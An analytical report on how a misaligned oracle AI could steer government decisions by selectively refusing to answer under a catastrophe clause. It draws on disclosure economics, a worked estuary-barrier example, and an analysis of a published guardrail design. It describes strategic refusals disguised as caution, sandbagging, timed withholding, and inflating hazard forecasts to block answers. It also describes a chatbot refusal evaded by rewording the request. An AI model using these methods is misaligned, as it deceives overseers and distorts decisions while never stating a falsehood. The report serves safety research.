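# How a misaligned oracle could steer people by refusing to answer

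## What it means for an oracle to have a right to refuse

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Its answers may be text, a number, or a yes or no. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety discussion site LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment of the idea is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages. The debate concerns oracles that know more than the people who consult them and can predict the effects of their answers, rather than trivial cases such as a pocket calculator.

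Some designs include a catastrophe clause, which lets the oracle refuse a question when the predicted result of answering is catastrophic. By choosing which questions to leave unanswered, the oracle partly controls what people know when they make choices. An oracle with preferences of its own could use the clause to shift those choices without stating a falsehood.

### Why people preferred a system that only answers

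The case for oracles starts with confinement, which removes the many physical ways a system with access to factories could escape its operators. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a Faraday cage, a concrete bunker, and explosives that a human can trigger, and notes that engineers understand such measures well.

The same paper also argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each group would have to give it most of their own values. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. That specification is far shorter than anyone's full set of values and so, on this argument, far easier to get right.

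A clause letting the oracle refuse when an answer could lead to catastrophe would undo part of this agreement, because the oracle would need a standard for which outcomes count as catastrophic, and the groups would again disagree about that. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a question-answering system with a rule for withholding answers. They leave the choice of harmful event to humans and call it a very difficult normative question. They concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They don't think their own design needs a perfect definition, because the definition affects only what the deployed system withholds and how they analyse its safety, but this offers little reassurance to someone worried about withholding.

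Confining an oracle is not a complete safeguard, because its words still reach people. The companion paper cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to persuade people to let him out, though they stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. He succeeded in three of five attempts. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they show that a person can influence others through text alone. Limiting an oracle's output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow such persuasion, but according to the paper, the oracle could still push human development in a chosen direction through the content of its answers.

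An oracle can also refuse to answer. This differs from answering "undetermined", which is a claim about the evidence, because a refusal under a catastrophe clause is a claim about the effects of giving the answer.

This matters mainly if an oracle has preferences. Yudkowsky, quoted in Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* (2014), thought that it would need goals of some kind, because a powerful question-answerer has to plan how it gathers knowledge and pick one answer out of all possible responses, which is already a search for a narrow target. Such goals need not include preferences about the outside world, and Bengio and colleagues argue that training can avoid those preferences. They would train a predictor on how well it accounts for a fixed body of data and never on the effects of its predictions, so that training gives it no reason to prefer one future over another. However,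 their safety result is a bound that holds under stated assumptions, and they have not yet built the system. An operator therefore has to allow for a misaligned oracle, meaning one that prefers some outcomes its operators do not want and chooses its outputs partly to bring them about.

### True answers that do harm

Designers would accept the risk of a refusing oracle because an accurate answer can itself be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The types of hazard differ in how much information has to spread. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because the idea of making a bomb from a fission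 reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print, when someone points out the most potent of them and saves an adversary the search.

Refusing to answer can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an oracle that answers ninety questions about a virus and refuses the next one shows readers which question to investigate.

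Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. It establishes that some answers could be too dangerous to release, but leaves open whether an oracle would meet one every day or once in a decade. The frequency matters because the plausibility of any given refusal depends partly on how rare such answers are.

An alternative to refusing is to write an answer that helps only people with good intentions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models the AI as an oracle that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker can compute at least as well as the defender. If the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker find his, because he can work out hers and then solve a system of linear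 equations. To avoid this, the AI must advise only the defender, which requires knowing who is asking.

Partial answers do better in some cases. In a second model, the AI knows a fact about the world that the players do not. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which revealing part of the fact helps the defender without helping the attacker, but revealing all of it does not achieve this. Most requests for advice are not zero-sum contests, so neither result carries over directly to a government questioning an oracle. Still, the results show that the honest party is sometimes better off when the system withholds something, and a misaligned oracle would exploit the freedom to do so.

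### A hundred questions, three refusals

Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a barrier across a tidal estuary. It asks an oracle 100 questions about geology, shipping, maintenance, cost and many other topics. The oracle answers 97 of them, and the answers that the government's engineers can check turn out to be correct. It refuses the other three, stating each time that an answer would carry too high a risk of catastrophe.

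The three questions are where a small explosive charge would do the most damage to the finished barrier, how the neighbouring country would respond to the construction, and how likely the final cost is to be more than double the estimate.

The sabotage question is obviously hazardous. The question about the neighbour might be too, if the answer described a military response that either side could set off by acting on that answer. The cost question looks harmless, but a system that forecasts better than any economist might foresee that a leaked figure could lead to the collapse of the banks behind the project. Or it might refuse simply because it wants the barrier built and the true figure would have stopped the project.

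### Who judges the hazard

What an official can infer from these refusals depends on who judged the answer too dangerous to release. Designers can leave that judgement to the oracle. It works out an answer, estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of catastrophe (the hazard estimate), and refuses to answer if the estimate is too high. The same system then produces the answer, the estimate and the decision, and the operators see only the decision.

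Designers can instead assign the decision to refuse to a guardrail, a separate component that releases or withholds each prediction. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor always returns a probability and never refuses. The guardrail's code compares the predicted probability of a harmful event if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld, and blocks the answer when the difference reaches a threshold. Humans choose the event and the threshold, and auditors can inspect the criteria in the code.

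That is a real gain in transparency, but it does not extend to the odds the guardrail uses. Those odds come from a predictor, and in the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, the same predictor also produced the answer. If it exaggerates the danger of the cost question, the guardrail will withhold the answer even though it is working as designed.

The remaining option is for humans to write a list of forbidden subjects in advance, such as pathogen synthesis, weapon design, and ways to sabotage infrastructure. Somebody still has to decide whether a question falls under one of these subjects, and people will disagree about borderline questions. But they can settle those disagreements by comparing the wording of the question with the wording of the list, without having to predict the effects of an answer.

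If an oracle's list forbids help with sabotage and nothing else relevant to the estuary questions, the oracle still refuses the question about the explosive charge, and an official can point to the line that forbids it. The oracle answers the other two questions. Only a self-judging oracle or a guardrail could have refused those because of a predicted catastrophe, since only these arrangements act on the system's own forecasts.

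A right to refuse is attractive because the oracle can use its forecasts to judge which answers would be dangerous. A list of banned topics covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and people want a superhuman forecaster partly for the dangers that nobody has thought of. A list can also block harmless answers. A heading such as "military responses of foreign states" would block the question about the neighbour every time, even if the true answer were that the neighbour does not care.

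### How this differs from a chatbot that declines

Most AI refusals that people encounter in 2026 come from chatbots, and these refusals depend much more on a list of what to decline than on a forecast of what an answer would cause. A developer writes a policy on what its model should decline, trains the model to follow it, and often adds classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers for forbidden content. The model does some forecasting when the policy tells it to weigh likely harm. But if the developer publishes the policy, a user can still compare a refusal with it and argue that the model misapplied the rule.

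Users can also probe the refusal by rewording the request. Mattsson and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model declined to help a user who wanted to say things that would make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to suspect the coworker of planning the same thing, the model described patterns to expect and gave sample remarks. A malicious user could take the strategies from the second reply, so the refusal protected very little. An outsider can therefore find an inconsistency in a deployed model's refusals with two prompts and no special access, though the prompts do not reveal which rule or part of the training produced it.

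The refusal of the cost question can't be checked this way, because it rests on a prediction about what would happen if the government learned the figure, and no published rulebook contains that prediction. Rewording the question doesn't help much either. The figure would have much the same effects however the question was phrased, so an honest oracle should refuse every version, and a dishonest one has every reason to do the same.

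### Justified and strategic refusals

The official needs to know which of the three refusals to respect. A refusal is justified if the answer really is too dangerous to release. A refusal is strategic if the oracle withholds the answer because it would move people away from what the oracle wants.

A refusal can meet both definitions or neither, because whether it is strategic depends on the oracle's motive, not on whether the answer is dangerous. The answer about the neighbouring country might risk a war and also be the best argument against the barrier. An oracle that wanted the barrier built could then withhold the answer for that reason and still be right about the danger. An honest oracle can also overestimate a danger and withhold a harmless answer with no strategic motive. Proof that the cost figure was safe to publish would therefore show that the refusal was either mistaken or strategic,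 but not which.

A competent misaligned oracle would mix strategic refusals with justified ones. It would refuse the sabotage question, as any sensible system would, answer 97 questions well, and refuse the cost question so that this refusal also looks like caution. This is selective refusal, and it works because the oracle's record on everything else is good. Refusals could also hide what the oracle can do, which would be a form of sandbagging, or deliberately showing less ability than one has.

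The government has to decide whether to grant the right, preferably before it asks the first question. Without the right, it receives all 100 answers, including the one that would be valuable to a saboteur. If the oracle may refuse only because of dangers on a written list, the government remains exposed to any the list omits. If the oracle may refuse based on its forecasts, the government must also define what counts as a catastrophe, how large a hazard estimate justifies a refusal, and what officials may do after one. It also needs some way to find out whether the cost question was harmless.

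Refusing to answer is not necessarily the cautious choice here. Bengio and colleagues built their rule for settings where withholding an answer is the conservative option and leads to inaction, and they say other settings need a separate analysis. A funding decision may well be one of those other settings, because the government will vote on the barrier whether or not it learns the likely cost.

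## Estimating how much influence withheld answers give

An oracle trying to get the estuary barrier built can influence the government's vote by withholding the right fact. Its influence depends on how many answers it is allowed to withhold and on what officials conclude when it withholds one.

All of this assumes an oracle that considers the effects of its own outputs. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call such an oracle "consequence-aware" and one that ignores those effects "consequence-blind". A consequence-blind oracle would have no motive to steer anybody, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. A catastrophe clause makes the problem worse, because an oracle that judges the hazards of its own answers has to predict the effects of people reading each one.

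### Steering without a false statement

The simplest way for the oracle to steer a decision by refusing to answer is to hide a drawback of the option it favours. Suppose the government's engineers expect the barrier to cost 4 billion euros, ministers would cancel it if they expected it to cost 6 billion, and the oracle forecasts 9 billion. Ministers would cancel the barrier if the oracle answered the cost question, so it refuses, and they vote using the engineers' figure. The refusal works because ministers already believe the barrier will cost less than it really will. If the oracle had forecast 3 billion, it would have answered, because the lower figure would have strengthened the case for the barrier.

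The oracle can get a similar result by hiding a merit of a rival option. Officials might ask how much flood damage a restored salt marsh would prevent. If the marsh would prevent as much as the barrier for a tenth of the price, an oracle that favours the barrier has a reason to refuse, even though the question never mentions the barrier. An official who assumes that refusals hide bad news will then conclude that the marsh performs badly, and become more likely to choose the barrier. Suspicion helps only if the official knows which option the oracle favours.

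*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies this kind of steering in sales. A seller decides what to disclose about an object to a buyer who knows neither what the object is worth nor how much the seller earns from selling it. The seller's best disclosure rule moves sales from less profitable objects to more profitable ones. Onuchic shows that telling the buyer how profitable the object is can leave the buyer worse off, because a seller who can no longer steer may have less reason to disclose anything. Operators may be unable to reveal an oracle's motives in the same way, since they would first have to find out what it wants.

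A temporary refusal can be enough to affect a decision. If the vote is in March, the oracle can say in February that the cost figure is too dangerous to release while the banks behind the project are refinancing, and supply it in May. Its record then shows a correct answer to every question. *Not Only What but also When* models this kind of timing for a manager who may receive two pieces of news over two periods. One of its examples is a drug company that can delay publishing the results of a clinical trial, while investors' beliefs about the trial affect its share price. When deciding whether to disclose one result, the manager must also consider what else he might learn and disclose later. An oracle that knows the date of the vote has a simpler problem, because the answer can no longer change the result after that date.

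Refusing an early question can also stop people from reaching later ones. Suppose officials ask how sediment would settle behind the barrier. The answer would have led them to ask about dredging, and then about the cost of dredging over fifty years, which is high enough to defeat the case for the barrier. If the oracle refuses the sediment question, officials may never ask the others, and the record shows one refusal on a dull technical point. *Too much information?* (2008), a news report on work by the economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, gives a commercial parallel. Even if a drug company must publish the findings of every study it runs, it can skip follow-up trials when preliminary trials show no short-term side effects.

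### Counting the possible records

With 100 questions and at most three refusals, the oracle can refuse none of them (1 way), one (100 ways), two (4,950 ways) or three (161,700 ways). That makes 166,751 possible records, none of which contains a false statement. Choosing among them gives the oracle about 17 bits of freedom, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. With no limit on refusals, it would have 100 bits, one for each question.

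These figures measure how much choice the oracle has, which is only loosely related to its influence. Most of the 166,751 records would lead to the same vote, because few ministers will change their minds over a detail like the width of a shipping lock. The oracle also has to decide on each question as it arrives, so it may use up a refusal early and need it later. But the vote has only two outcomes, and one well-placed refusal may be enough to change it. Having many possible records helps the oracle mostly because it can look for one that both changes the vote and seems innocent.

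### Why wary readers can defeat silence

So far the officials have learned nothing from a refusal, but they could treat it as evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that doing so can make withholding useless. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns a larger commission the more he sells. He can conceal any of the data or be as vague about it as he likes, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because a product demonstration might expose a false claim or the law might forbid one. A misaligned oracle that never lies is in much the same position.

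Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that a silent salesman's product is average, at 50. Any salesman whose product is better than that gains by revealing its quality, so only those below 50 stay silent. Buyers who work this out lower their estimate to 25. Salesmen between 25 and 50 then reveal their quality too, the estimate falls to 12.5, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers conclude that a silent salesman has the worst possible product. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Buyers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

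If the estuary officials behaved like Milgrom's buyers, they would take the oracle's refusal to answer the cost question to mean that it forecast the highest conceivable cost. The oracle would then do better to disclose the 9 billion figure.

Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. Officials can see an explicit refusal, so it meets the second condition. The dredging questions fail that condition because officials never asked them, and so saw no refusal that might make them suspicious.

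### Why the clause protects a silent oracle

Unravelling also requires that silence has no innocent explanation. Dye dropped this requirement in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) by supposing that a company's manager sometimes has no news. Investors cannot distinguish a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so their estimate of a silent company's value falls between the estimates they would make in each case. The manager discloses news that would raise this estimate and withholds the rest. Jung and Kwon develop the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

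Jung and Kwon also suggest how investors might catch such a manager. If investors learn bad news from another source, and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, he evidently had that information while he was silent. An oracle might expose itself in the same way if it called the cost figure too dangerous to release, then released it as soon as a newspaper printed a higher one.

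Under a catastrophe clause, officials expect even an honest oracle to refuse some questions, so a refusal no longer proves that the news is bad. This gives the oracle the same kind of excuse as the manager, who may not have the information.

### A worked example

The calculation below is original to this report. It applies Dye's reasoning to a catastrophe clause to estimate how much an oracle could hide from careful readers.

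Let v be the value of a project, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A share h of answers about v are truly hazardous, whatever the value of v. The oracle knows v and refuses every hazardous answer, and its goal is to make officials' estimate of v as high as possible. Officials know h and the oracle's goal, but they can't tell which refused answers were hazardous.

Write t for the officials' estimate of v after a refusal. If a harmless answer would reveal a value above t, the oracle gains by giving it. If the value is below t, the oracle gains by refusing. The refused answers therefore come from two groups:

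- Hazardous answers are a share h of all answers, and their average value is 1/2.
- Harmless answers that the oracle withholds are a share (1 − h)t of all answers. Their values lie evenly between 0 and t, so they average t/2.

Officials who reason correctly set their estimate to the average over both groups:

t = (h × 1/2 + (1 − h)t × t/2) / (h + (1 − h)t)

Multiplying out gives (1 − h)t² + 2ht − h = 0, and the positive solution is t = √h/(1 + √h). The total refusal rate, h + (1 − h)t, simplifies to √h. Hazardous answers account for h of that, so the strategic fraction of refusals is 1 − √h.

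If 1% of answers are hazardous, √h is 0.1. The oracle then withholds every value below about 0.09 and refuses 10% of questions, and nine in ten of those refusals are strategic. This counts every refusal of a hazardous answer as justified, but in a few of those cases v is also below 0.09, so the oracle had a strategic motive too. Including them would raise the strategic share to about 91%.

| Truly hazardous answers (h) | Oracle withholds values below | Questions refused | Refusals that are strategic |
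|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |

The refusal rate falls only with the square root of the rate of real hazards. If hazardous answers were a hundred times rarer, the oracle would still refuse a tenth as often as before, and an even larger share of its refusals would be strategic.

These shares are more alarming than the errors they cause. Out of 100 projects with h at 1%, the oracle strategically withholds the value of about nine. Those nine are worth 0.045 on average and officials estimate them at 0.09, which is a small mistake. The oracle also withholds the value of one project because the answer really is hazardous. That project is an ordinary one, worth 0.5 on average, but officials estimate it at 0.09 too, which is far too low. Over many projects, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.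 Careful officials keep the oracle's influence small by treating honest refusals almost as harshly as dishonest ones.

### Readers who trust the oracle, or don't know what it wants

The oracle can hide far more from officials who trust its refusals. They assume a refused project is average, worth 1/2, so the oracle gains by withholding every harmless answer below 1/2. With h at 1%, it would refuse about half of all questions, and officials would overestimate the strategically withheld projects by 0.25 on average. Refusing that often would probably make even trusting officials suspicious, so an oracle that expected more questions would have reason to save its refusals for the decisions it cared about most.

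Perfectly rational officials are in the same position if, as far as they can tell, the oracle is equally likely to want v to look high or low. An oracle that wants v to look high withholds low values, and one that wants v to look low withholds high values. These possibilities cancel out, so the officials' estimate after a refusal stays at 1/2. An oracle that favours the project can then hide every value below 1/2. This holds for any h, even zero, so uncertainty about the oracle's preferences can protect it even if no answer is dangerous.

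This protection disappears only when officials are very sure which way the oracle leans. If they are 90% confident that it favours the project, and h is 1%, an oracle that does favour the project can hide everything below about 0.26, nearly three times the range it could hide if they were certain.

Officials may also doubt that the oracle is misaligned. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is, and that if so it wants v to look high. With h still at 1%, a misaligned oracle could hide any value of v below about 0.23. It could hide more if officials thought misalignment was less likely.

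### Which assumptions matter

If v were not uniformly distributed, the numbers would change, but the oracle would still withhold values below the officials' estimate, and the officials would still adjust for it.

The assumption that hazard and value are independent matters more. A damning cost figure might cause a bank run because it is damning, and then even an honest oracle's refusal would be evidence against the project. If the hazardous projects had an average value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, with 1% of answers hazardous and the harmless ones still spread evenly, a misaligned oracle could hide only values below about 0.04. If the hazardous answers were mostly about valuable projects, it could hide more than in the main example.

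Officials also need to know h, and it's hard to see how they would. If they believe that 10% of answers are hazardous when only 1% are, they will estimate a refused project at 0.24, and the oracle can hide everything below that. If the oracle supplies the hazard estimates, it could encourage this mistake.

The model also treats each question separately. Over many questions, officials could compare the pattern of refusals with the pattern expected from an honest oracle. Statistical tests for skewed refusals rely on this comparison.

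Finally, the oracle in the model wants the highest possible estimate of a project's value, but a vote depends only on whether that estimate reaches a threshold. Suppose the government builds any project it values at 0.4 or more. Wary officials who know what the oracle wants value a project it refuses to discuss at 0.09 and reject it, so a strategic refusal gains the oracle nothing. Trusting officials value the same project at 0.5 and approve it, so they build every bad project the oracle refuses to discuss. For a yes-or-no decision, what officials assume after a refusal can matter more than the share of refusals that are strategic.

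### How people read silence in experiments

Unravelling depends on readers inferring that they should be suspicious of withheld information, and laboratory evidence suggests that many are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction that people with private information will volunteer it. They used a simple game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it, and asked players to state their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

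Jin and colleagues found that, without repeated feedback, receivers acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, but many weren't suspicious enough of what senders had withheld. So the problem seems to be partly what receivers believed silence meant, and not only a failure to act on those beliefs. Officials dealing with an oracle may get little such feedback, because the answer stays hidden after both a justified refusal and a successful strategic one.

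A laboratory game is quite different from a cabinet meeting, where officials have advisers and more time to think. But the senders in the experiment were ordinary people, and they predicted the receivers' behaviour well enough to exploit it. A superhuman forecaster should be able to do at least as well.

The oracle can gain even if only some officials are trusting. Suppose half of them take refusals at face value, the other half reason correctly, and the oracle cares about their average estimate. In the worked example with h at 1%, it could then hide everything below about 0.34. If only one official in five were trusting, it could hide everything below about 0.19, which is still twice as much as when all of them reason correctly.

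### Influence by stopping the flow of information

Officials can draw conclusions from a refusal because they assume that the oracle already knows the answer. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, show that someone can steer a decision without knowing anything the decision-maker doesn't. In their model, a leader gathers evidence that he and the decision-maker see at the same moment, and his only power is to decide when to stop. The decision-maker then acts on that evidence. She understands why he stops, but she can't infer any hidden bad news from it because she has seen everything he has.

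They give the example of the chair of a hiring committee, who can call a vote or ask for one more reference letter. A newspaper can similarly influence opinion on foreign policy by bringing its reporters home at the right moment, without printing anything untrue.

An oracle would be in this position if it ran a series of tests for the government, published each result at once, and then used the catastrophe clause to block the next test. The comparison is imperfect because a good forecaster will usually have some idea of how the next test would turn out. To the extent that it does, its refusal carries information, and officials again have grounds for suspicion.

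Brocas and Carrillo calculate how strong the effect can be. In their numerical example, adapted here to the barrier, the design is either sound or unsound, everyone initially thinks these equally likely, and officials will build once they are two-thirds sure it is sound. The leader wants the barrier built either way, so he keeps testing until their confidence reaches two-thirds, and then he stops. If their confidence falls, he continues, since later results may still raise it, and he gives up only when everyone is practically certain the design is unsound.

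With a sound design, confidence eventually reaches two-thirds. With an unsound one, misleading results still take it there half of the time. The reason is that officials' beliefs have to be right on average. Among the designs that reach two-thirds confidence, two must be sound for every one that is unsound. Since sound and unsound designs are equally common and all the sound ones get through, half of the unsound ones must get through as well. More generally, if the starting probability of a sound design is p and officials need confidence α to build, the chance that they build an unsound one is

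p/(1 − p) × (1 − α)/α

The leader therefore gets his barrier in three-quarters of all cases. If the tests had continued until everyone knew the truth, he would have got it in half of them.

This is the leader's best strategy when he cares mainly about getting the full barrier. The model also includes a middle option, which here could be a smaller barrier. If he values that option highly enough, he also stops testing when confidence falls to the lowest level at which officials would still choose it, because another bad result could lose him the smaller barrier too.

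His power also depends on the decision having a threshold. If the chance of approval rose in proportion to confidence in the design, stopping early would gain him nothing on average. An oracle therefore has more to gain from this method when officials face a yes-or-no vote than when they can adjust a budget gradually.

The decision-maker does better if she can pay to learn the truth herself. In a symmetric version of the model, the leader then has to keep supplying evidence until she is confident enough not to pay. Suppose an independent study of the barrier costs officials 15% of what the middle option is worth to them. Under Brocas and Carrillo's formulas, the leader then has to raise officials' confidence to 90% before he can safely stop, and the chance that they build an unsound barrier falls from a half to a ninth. Officials never commission the study, because being able to do so is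 enough to make the leader supply the evidence. As the cost of the study approaches zero, the leader's advantage disappears, but if the cost exceeds half the value of the middle option, being able to commission the study has no effect.

In a later version, *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo found that competing sources of information also weaken the effect and can sometimes remove it, according to the University of Southern California. A government consulting an oracle may have trouble finding such a source. It can commission its own survey of the seabed, but an independent forecast of how the neighbouring country would respond might cost far more or be unavailable. People would most want an oracle for questions like that one, and its refusals to answer them would be the hardest to work around.

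## Writing the refusal rule, and what it leaves unguarded

A misaligned oracle can hide more when an honest one would refuse more often, which depends on the refusal rule the designers write. The most precise recent rule is the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues. It measures, in log-odds, the danger of releasing an answer, and is part of what they call the scaffold, the ordinary code around their predictor that determines what gets published.

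### How the guardrail decides

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An event with a 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and one with a 0.1% chance has log-odds of about −6.91. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever they were before.

Designers choose the harmful event, H, and a threshold, α. When a question comes in, the guardrail gets two forecasts of H from the predictor. One assumes that the scaffold releases the answer, q, and the other assumes that it releases nothing. The guardrail then calculates

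rise = log-odds(H after releasing q) − log-odds(H after releasing nothing)

and withholds the answer if the rise is α or more. It treats a negative rise as zero, so an answer that makes H less likely always gets through. It gives no weight to any other benefit of answering, such as saving a government 5 billion euros.

In the question about the cost of the estuary barrier, let H be a collapse of the national banking system. Suppose the cost figure is harmless, so the chance of a collapse is 0.10% whether or not the government sees it. An honest predictor reports 0.10% for both cases, so the log-odds of H don't rise and the guardrail releases the figure. Now suppose α is 0.1 and a misaligned predictor exaggerates the chance by two in 10,000, reporting 0.12% for the case where the figure is released. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −6.72, or by about 0.18, which is more than α, so the guardrail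 withholds the figure.

The predictor could also leave the first forecast at 0.10% and predict that silence would lower the chance to 0.083%. The rise is then about 0.19. The predictor can block the answer this way by making silence look slightly safer, without overstating the danger of the answer.

The table gives the forecast at which a threshold of 0.1 blocks an answer.

| Chance of H if the system stays silent | Chance of H at which the guardrail withholds |
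|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 1.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1105% |
| 0.001% | 0.0011% |

For rare events, the rule responds to proportional changes. That makes sense if H is terrible, because a 10% increase in a small chance of disaster may still be worth avoiding. But a refusal can then depend on a difference in the fourth decimal place of H's probability.

Bengio and colleagues clip very small probabilities to a fixed floor so that the log-odds stay finite. Designers could also use this floor to limit false alarms. With a floor of 0.2%, the guardrail would treat 0.10% and 0.12% as the same number and release the cost figure. A predictor would have to claim a chance of about 0.22% to block it. But the guardrail would ignore real increases that stay below the floor.

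Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. If the oracle announces a 70% chance that the barrier's cost will double, cautious contractors may withdraw and make that forecast correct. If it announces 20%, they might stay and make that forecast correct instead. The scaffold looks for a forecast that the predictor would still give after allowing for the effect of publishing it. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that auditors can read. One suggested criterion is a lower predicted chance of H. A predictor that favoured the barrier could then get the 20% forecast published by predicting a slightly higher chance of H for the 70% one.

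### What counts as a dangerous predictor

The guardrail considers one answer at a time. To assess a predictor as a whole, Bengio and colleagues compare its behaviour behind the guardrail with constant abstention, a policy of never answering anything:

excess risk = log-odds(H under the guarded predictor) − log-odds(H under constant abstention)

Again, a negative result counts as zero. A predictor is considered dangerous if its excess risk is above a limit, A_safe, which the designers also choose. Both chances come from the honest posterior, which is the set of probabilities that Bayes's rule gives from a broad starting assumption and the training data. A predictor therefore can't pass by misreporting the danger. But nobody can calculate the honest posterior exactly.

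This definition does cover one kind of selective refusal. Suppose that if the oracle said nothing, the government would drop its plan for the barrier, and the chance of a banking collapse would be 0.1%. Instead, the oracle gives 97 reassuring answers and refuses to answer the question about cost. The government builds the barrier, the banks lend heavily to a project that costs more than twice the estimate, and the chance of a collapse rises to 2%. The excess risk is about 3.0, so the predictor counts as dangerous under any limit below that, even though every answer it gave was true.

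The guardrail could miss this while it was happening. If each of the 97 answers raised the log-odds by 0.05, each would stay under a threshold of 0.1. If those effects added up, the total would be 4.85, enough to turn a 0.1% chance into about 11%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest dividing A_safe among the answers. With A_safe at 0.5 and 100 questions, each answer could add at most 0.005. But this fix makes false alarms easier to cause, because a predictor could then block a harmless answer by reporting a chance of about 0.1005% instead of 0.1%.

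A predictor that blocks every answer behaves the same way as the baseline, constant abstention, so its excess risk is zero and it counts as safe whatever its reasons. A failure to warn can also count as safe. Suppose the banks are already in trouble, with a 5% chance of collapse, and an answer naming the weakest one would let regulators reduce that to 1%. With an honest predictor, the guardrail releases the answer because it lowers the risk. A misaligned predictor could falsely report that the answer would raise the risk, and the guardrail would block it. The chance of collapse would then stay at 5%, and if it would also have been 5% under constant abstention, the excess risk would be zero.

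The measure also ignores every outcome except H. If the oracle gets the barrier built by hiding the 9 billion euro forecast, and no bank collapses, its excess risk is still zero. Designers could choose a broader H. An example in the paper is a concentration of political resources in a single actor, which might be the AI system itself. Steering would then count if it went beyond what constant silence would have caused. But the guardrail can only withhold answers, so it could never correct a strategic refusal by releasing the answer.

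These gaps all come from treating silence as the cautious choice, which is a poor assumption when ministers will vote on the barrier even if the oracle refuses to answer.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If a huge number of predictors were generated at random, before any training, and sorted into narrow bands by loss, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest posterior. Training may accidentally increase the share of dangerous predictors in a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

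The proof is short. At any point in training, the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average of the shares in the different bands. No share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average can't either. The difficult part is showing that both numbers are small, and the authors concede that nobody can compute them directly. Their case relies on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.
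- Training doesn't greatly increase their share within a band, and it can't reach any set of predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start.
- The training process contains no signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers.
- Nobody has engineered the data or the starting assumptions to steer the world through the honest posterior.
- The honest posterior would itself stay within A_safe behind the same guardrail. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this.

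The argument for rarity is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many healthy users. Causing H might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The 1% is illustrative, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

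All those errors involve estimating hazards too low, whereas a predictor can hide the cost of the barrier by estimating one hazard too high. By the same rough arithmetic, 1% of predictors would make that error, compared with a fraction of 10^−20,000 in the chatbot case. Most would make it by accident, but officials would still lose the cost figure. Even three particular false alarms would occur together in one predictor in a million. The theorem doesn't limit how often this happens, because a predictor that only causes false alarms of this kind doesn't count as dangerous.

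*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit where the team works, excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety claim. An accidental false alarm about the cost figure would be such a mistake.

### Why the predictor might have no motive to refuse

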